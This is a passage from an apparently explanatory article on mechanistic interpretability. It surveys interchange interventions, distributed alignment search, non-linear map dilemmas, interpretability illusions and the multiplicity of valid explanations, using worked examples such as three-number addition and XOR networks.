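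Opus 4.8 is good at guessing causes from a conversation, which left the tools less to add. The comparison is still fair, because someone auditing a model can use Opus 4.8 too. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar result when they tested whether NLAs could identify if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The NLAs stopped improving on this task early in training, and changes that helped on other tasks made no difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, even a perfectly accurate description of the activations would not reveal this, and researchers would have to remove the hint and run the model again.

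## How to test whether a model uses an abstraction

Removing a misleading hint and rerunning a model shows whether the hint affected the answer, but not what the model did with it. To claim that a model uses a particular rule, researchers need several kinds of evidence, because each kind rules out different alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims that people often treat as one: that a network contains some information, that its computation uses the information, that a component uses it for a particular job, and that several such components work together as a mechanism. The table below starts with two weaker claims, about the data and the outputs.

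| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fits the examples | The rule is true of the data | The network follows another rule |
| The rule predicts the network's answers | The network behaves as if it followed the rule | It reaches the same answers by other steps |
| A probe can read one of the rule's variables from the activations | The information is present | Nothing later in the network uses it |
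| Removing or changing those activations changes the answer | The activations matter | They do a different job |
| Swapping them between runs changes the answer as the rule predicts | They play the variable's part in the rule | The swap works through a route the network does not normally use |
| Earlier and later steps also change as predicted | The network carries out the rule's steps | Another description fits equally well |

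Amnesic probing, for example, can show that activations matter, but this may reveal little about what a component does. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a case from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect does not isolate what the region does.

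### Swapping a sum between two runs

An interchange intervention tests a more exact prediction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose researchers think that the network computes (a + b) + c and that a certain group of units holds a + b. They can test this in three steps:

1. Run the network on 2, 3, 4 and save the group's activations, which should represent 5.
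2. Run it on 1, 1, 1, but replace the group's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the network finish. It should output 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 3.

Other hypotheses about the group mostly predict other outputs.

| What the group holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 3 |
| a | 4 |
| b | 5 |
| a + b | 6 |
| c | 6 |
| a + c | 7 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + b + c | 9 |

The hypothesis predicts an output of 6, but a group that held c would also produce 6, because 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. A second swap, from a run on 2, 3, 5, can distinguish the two cases, because the output would be 6 if the group holds a + b and 7 if it holds c. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm predicts.

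If every swap succeeds for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching units in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and also defines swaps within swaps, where the saved activations come from a run the researchers had already altered.

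A group of units that stored a and b separately, without adding them, would still get a perfect score on tests for a + b, because moving both numbers has the same effect as moving their sum. To show that the network has already added them, researchers could check that the group has the same activations for 2 and 3 as for 1 and 4.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that judge the relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT had about 88% accuracy, and swaps showed that it partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler model, with 46% accuracy, showed no such structure.

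In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the three-number example on GPT-2 small, a language model they had trained further until it added numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, which suggests that the model had not added anything yet. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, swaps of a + b worked better than swaps of a + c or b + c, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so c can't affect what it computes at b. But no partial sum was fully accurate in these layers.

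Pîslar and colleagues infer that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so they combine several algorithms and apply each to the inputs it fits. A combination that covers more of the inputs is less accurate.

Swapping the total worked perfectly at every layer, including the early layers, where the model seemed to store the three numbers separately. Moving everything the model has stored about 2, 3 and 4 necessarily moves their total too, so this result gives little evidence about where the addition happens.

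### When the map does the work

A network may spread a variable over many units that also represent other things. Pîslar and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations. After the rotation, a few of the new coordinates should hold the variable, and researchers can swap those coordinates alone. In the simplest case, the variable lies along one direction v of length 1. Moving it from run A into run B changes B's activations to

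h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

Training adjusts v until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect.

A rotation is a linear map, which can't do much computing of its own, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, for each answer, every layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

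In the addition example, a complicated enough map can make the swap succeed even if the network never computes a + b. The input 2, 3, 4 produces distinct activations, so the map can label them "a + b = 5". After the swap, the map has to turn "a + b = 5, c = 1" back into activations for the network. It can output the activations the network has on 2, 2, 2, and the network will then output 6. The swap succeeds because the map has computed 5 + 1 = 6.

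Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs are alike in being equal or unequal:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The task has only two possible answers. In a small network with random weights, which had not learned the task, the most complicated map still achieved over 80% accuracy.

Another test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the repeated name was the first or second in the list, then outputs the other name. For Pythia language models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy at every size tested. The largest of these models, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map fitted the algorithm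 almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues call their result a dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but with unrestricted maps they can find an algorithm in a network that doesn't contain it. They face the same difficulty when they decide how powerful a probe should be.

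### Many explanations for one small network

Strict tests can also accept several explanations at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this with simple logic gates:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

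(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search it exhaustively. They first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they counted the ways of labelling its units with logic gates that agreed with the activations. The average was about 536 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

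They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms and looking for units that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the units. No standard criterion singled out one of these explanations.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

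With XOR, more than one explanation is especially likely to pass the tests, because there are only four basic inputs and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its narrow final layers alone. Nobody can search a large language model this way, so we don't know how many explanations of one would pass the same tests.

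### Pathways a network does not normally use

A swap can also succeed by making the network do something it never does on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the third alone determines it. Suppose a researcher swaps activations along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the run with x = 5. The swap seems to have moved the input from one run to the other, although the third unit did not change. The output changed because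 the first unit differs between the runs, and swapping along a direction that includes both units made the second unit nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Using DAS, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to represent the order of the names. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. But swapping all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. And when they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and the corresponding removal lowered that reduction only to 127.5%.

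Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is genuine, also fails the removal test. Only the combination 2·h₂ + h₃ affects the output, so the test keeps the part of the third unit's direction that lies along this combination and removes the rest. With x = 1 and x = 5 again, swapping along the part that is left gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

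Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The suspicious direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on new ones.

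The objection to the removal test is sound, but it doesn't show that the copying network uses the misleading direction. The second unit is 0 on every input, so the network's ordinary copying can't depend on changes in that unit. Someone who only wants to control the output can still use the direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that their example depends partly on how the network is described, because rotating the hidden units would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

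Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem in which both directions vary on ordinary inputs. Imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and give it an extra unit that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. Suppose the extra unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Suppose also that a second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive ones "are". Both subjects are singular, so their activations might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the two coordinates, from "woman" into "man", gives

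(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5),

and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

An ordinary run would expose this mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But if every woman in the test sentences were plural and every man singular, ordinary runs would fit the false rule too. Sutter and colleagues also found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore does not fully protect against such mistakes.

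*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects behaviour after an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to find out how often swaps depend on them. The planted pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

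When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, it readily used them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except with a type of pathway designed to keep every unit within its normal range. Measuring how far an intervention pushed activations from their usual values did not help identify the false successes, which on this task tended to stay closer to those values than the true successes did.

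Their own test records the range of values each unit later in the network takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while keeping every unit within its range, and measures how much of the effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from true ones, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their ranges. When only the combination of units was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

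In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on one task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine. The problem therefore seems uncommon in ordinary use, although the test could have missed pathways in which each unit stayed within its normal range but the combination was abnormal.

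### Making the test harder to pass

Restricting the map is still worthwhile. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation for a causal variable, though small recurrent networks do have nonlinear representations. A linear map is therefore a reasonable place to start in a large language model, and a variable that only a very complicated map can find needs much more evidence.

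A null baseline is another safeguard. Testing on random-weight networks, which researchers have also done with sparse autoencoders, would have shown that 100% accuracy from a nonlinear map means little. Chance accuracy can be hard to work out. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model represents the path it did not choose, using pairs of two-answer problems whose correct answers always differed. A guesser who always gives different answers to the two problems will get both right half the time, compared with 25% for someone who guesses each answer independently. Sion discovered this by simulating such guessers, and changed the threshold before running the experiment.

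Researchers can also test an explanation method on a network they already understand. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of each colour in an image. They found that DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, picked out the right pixels but gave some positive credit and others negative credit, even when the pixels were close together and similar in colour.

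Another test uses unfamiliar inputs. In the experiment about who receives the mango, Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its accuracy was low, so it had probably learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. For the network that adds three numbers, researchers could leave every pair with a sum of 7 out of DAS's training and check whether swaps of 7 still work. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for claims about networks to be falsifiable, and predicting what will happen on new inputs is one of the simplest ways to make a claim falsifiable.

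The most demanding requirement is that the steps before and after a variable fit together. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should change when researchers disturb it and which should not. If a network computes (a + b) + c, for example, starting from the input 1, 1, 1 should give these results:

| Change | Units said to hold a + b | Output |
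|---|---|---|
| a becomes 4 | same activations as for 2 and 3 | 6 |
| a becomes 4, but the a + b units keep their old activations | held fixed | 3 |
| a becomes 2 and b becomes 0 | no change | 3 |
| c becomes 4 | no change | 6 |

If the output rises to 6 when the a + b units keep their old activations, then a must also affect the output through another path. If the units change when a becomes 2 and b becomes 0, they encode something besides the sum. Jacobian matching makes a similar comparison for small changes, but only between a layer's inputs and outputs.

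The direction for name order that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream fits the known circuit. Earlier work had identified attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write information about the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use it to copy the other name. The direction lies between these two groups of heads. Wu and colleagues traced the same variable and found that swapping a single direction succeeded 11% of the time before the attention step in one layer, 48% just after it, and 69% after the whole layer. The suspicious MLP direction had no comparable place in the known circuit.

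Connections between components can also explain results that would be puzzling if each component were considered alone. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a motor area in mice that were waiting to make a movement. When they silenced the area in one half of the brain, its preparatory activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. The best explanation is that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who tested only one half could have concluded that the area's activity didn't matter.

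Hu and colleagues say researchers should reapply their principles as evidence accumulates. They also warn that different ways of corrupting an input or scoring an output can lead to different conclusions about the same network. The paper is an argument about method and doesn't test whether researchers who follow the principles make fewer mistakes.

### One mechanism or several explanations

More than one explanation may pass all these tests, and Wu and colleagues see nothing wrong with this. A program that computes x − x + x copies its input, and one can say that it does so through the first x or through the last. They regard the copying network as a similar case, where the same computation has more than one correct abstraction. On this view, an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict and control a network, even if another explanation would do so equally well.

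Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But they point out that many people expect a mechanistic explanation to describe what happens inside a network, and don't feel they understand the network if thousands of incompatible explanations are equally acceptable. Choosing the simplest explanation may not help, because several can be equally simple, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, for example by showing that those parts have no effect.

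Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify the level of description, as with the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and the pizza algorithm. Hu and colleagues expect higher-level descriptions to be more stable in some cases, because studies have found that a model's algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that implement it change. Another reason for having several explanations is that a model may use different intermediate sums for different inputs, as Pîslar and colleagues' results suggest.

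Explanations at the same level can still conflict. If one researcher thinks a network adds a and b first and another thinks it adds b and c first, their explanations predict different outputs for some swaps, and experiments can show which prediction is right. The 45,543 labelled circuits in the XOR network passed Méloux and colleagues' tests, but some might fail a test that changes units outside the circuit. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment on the network can distinguish them.
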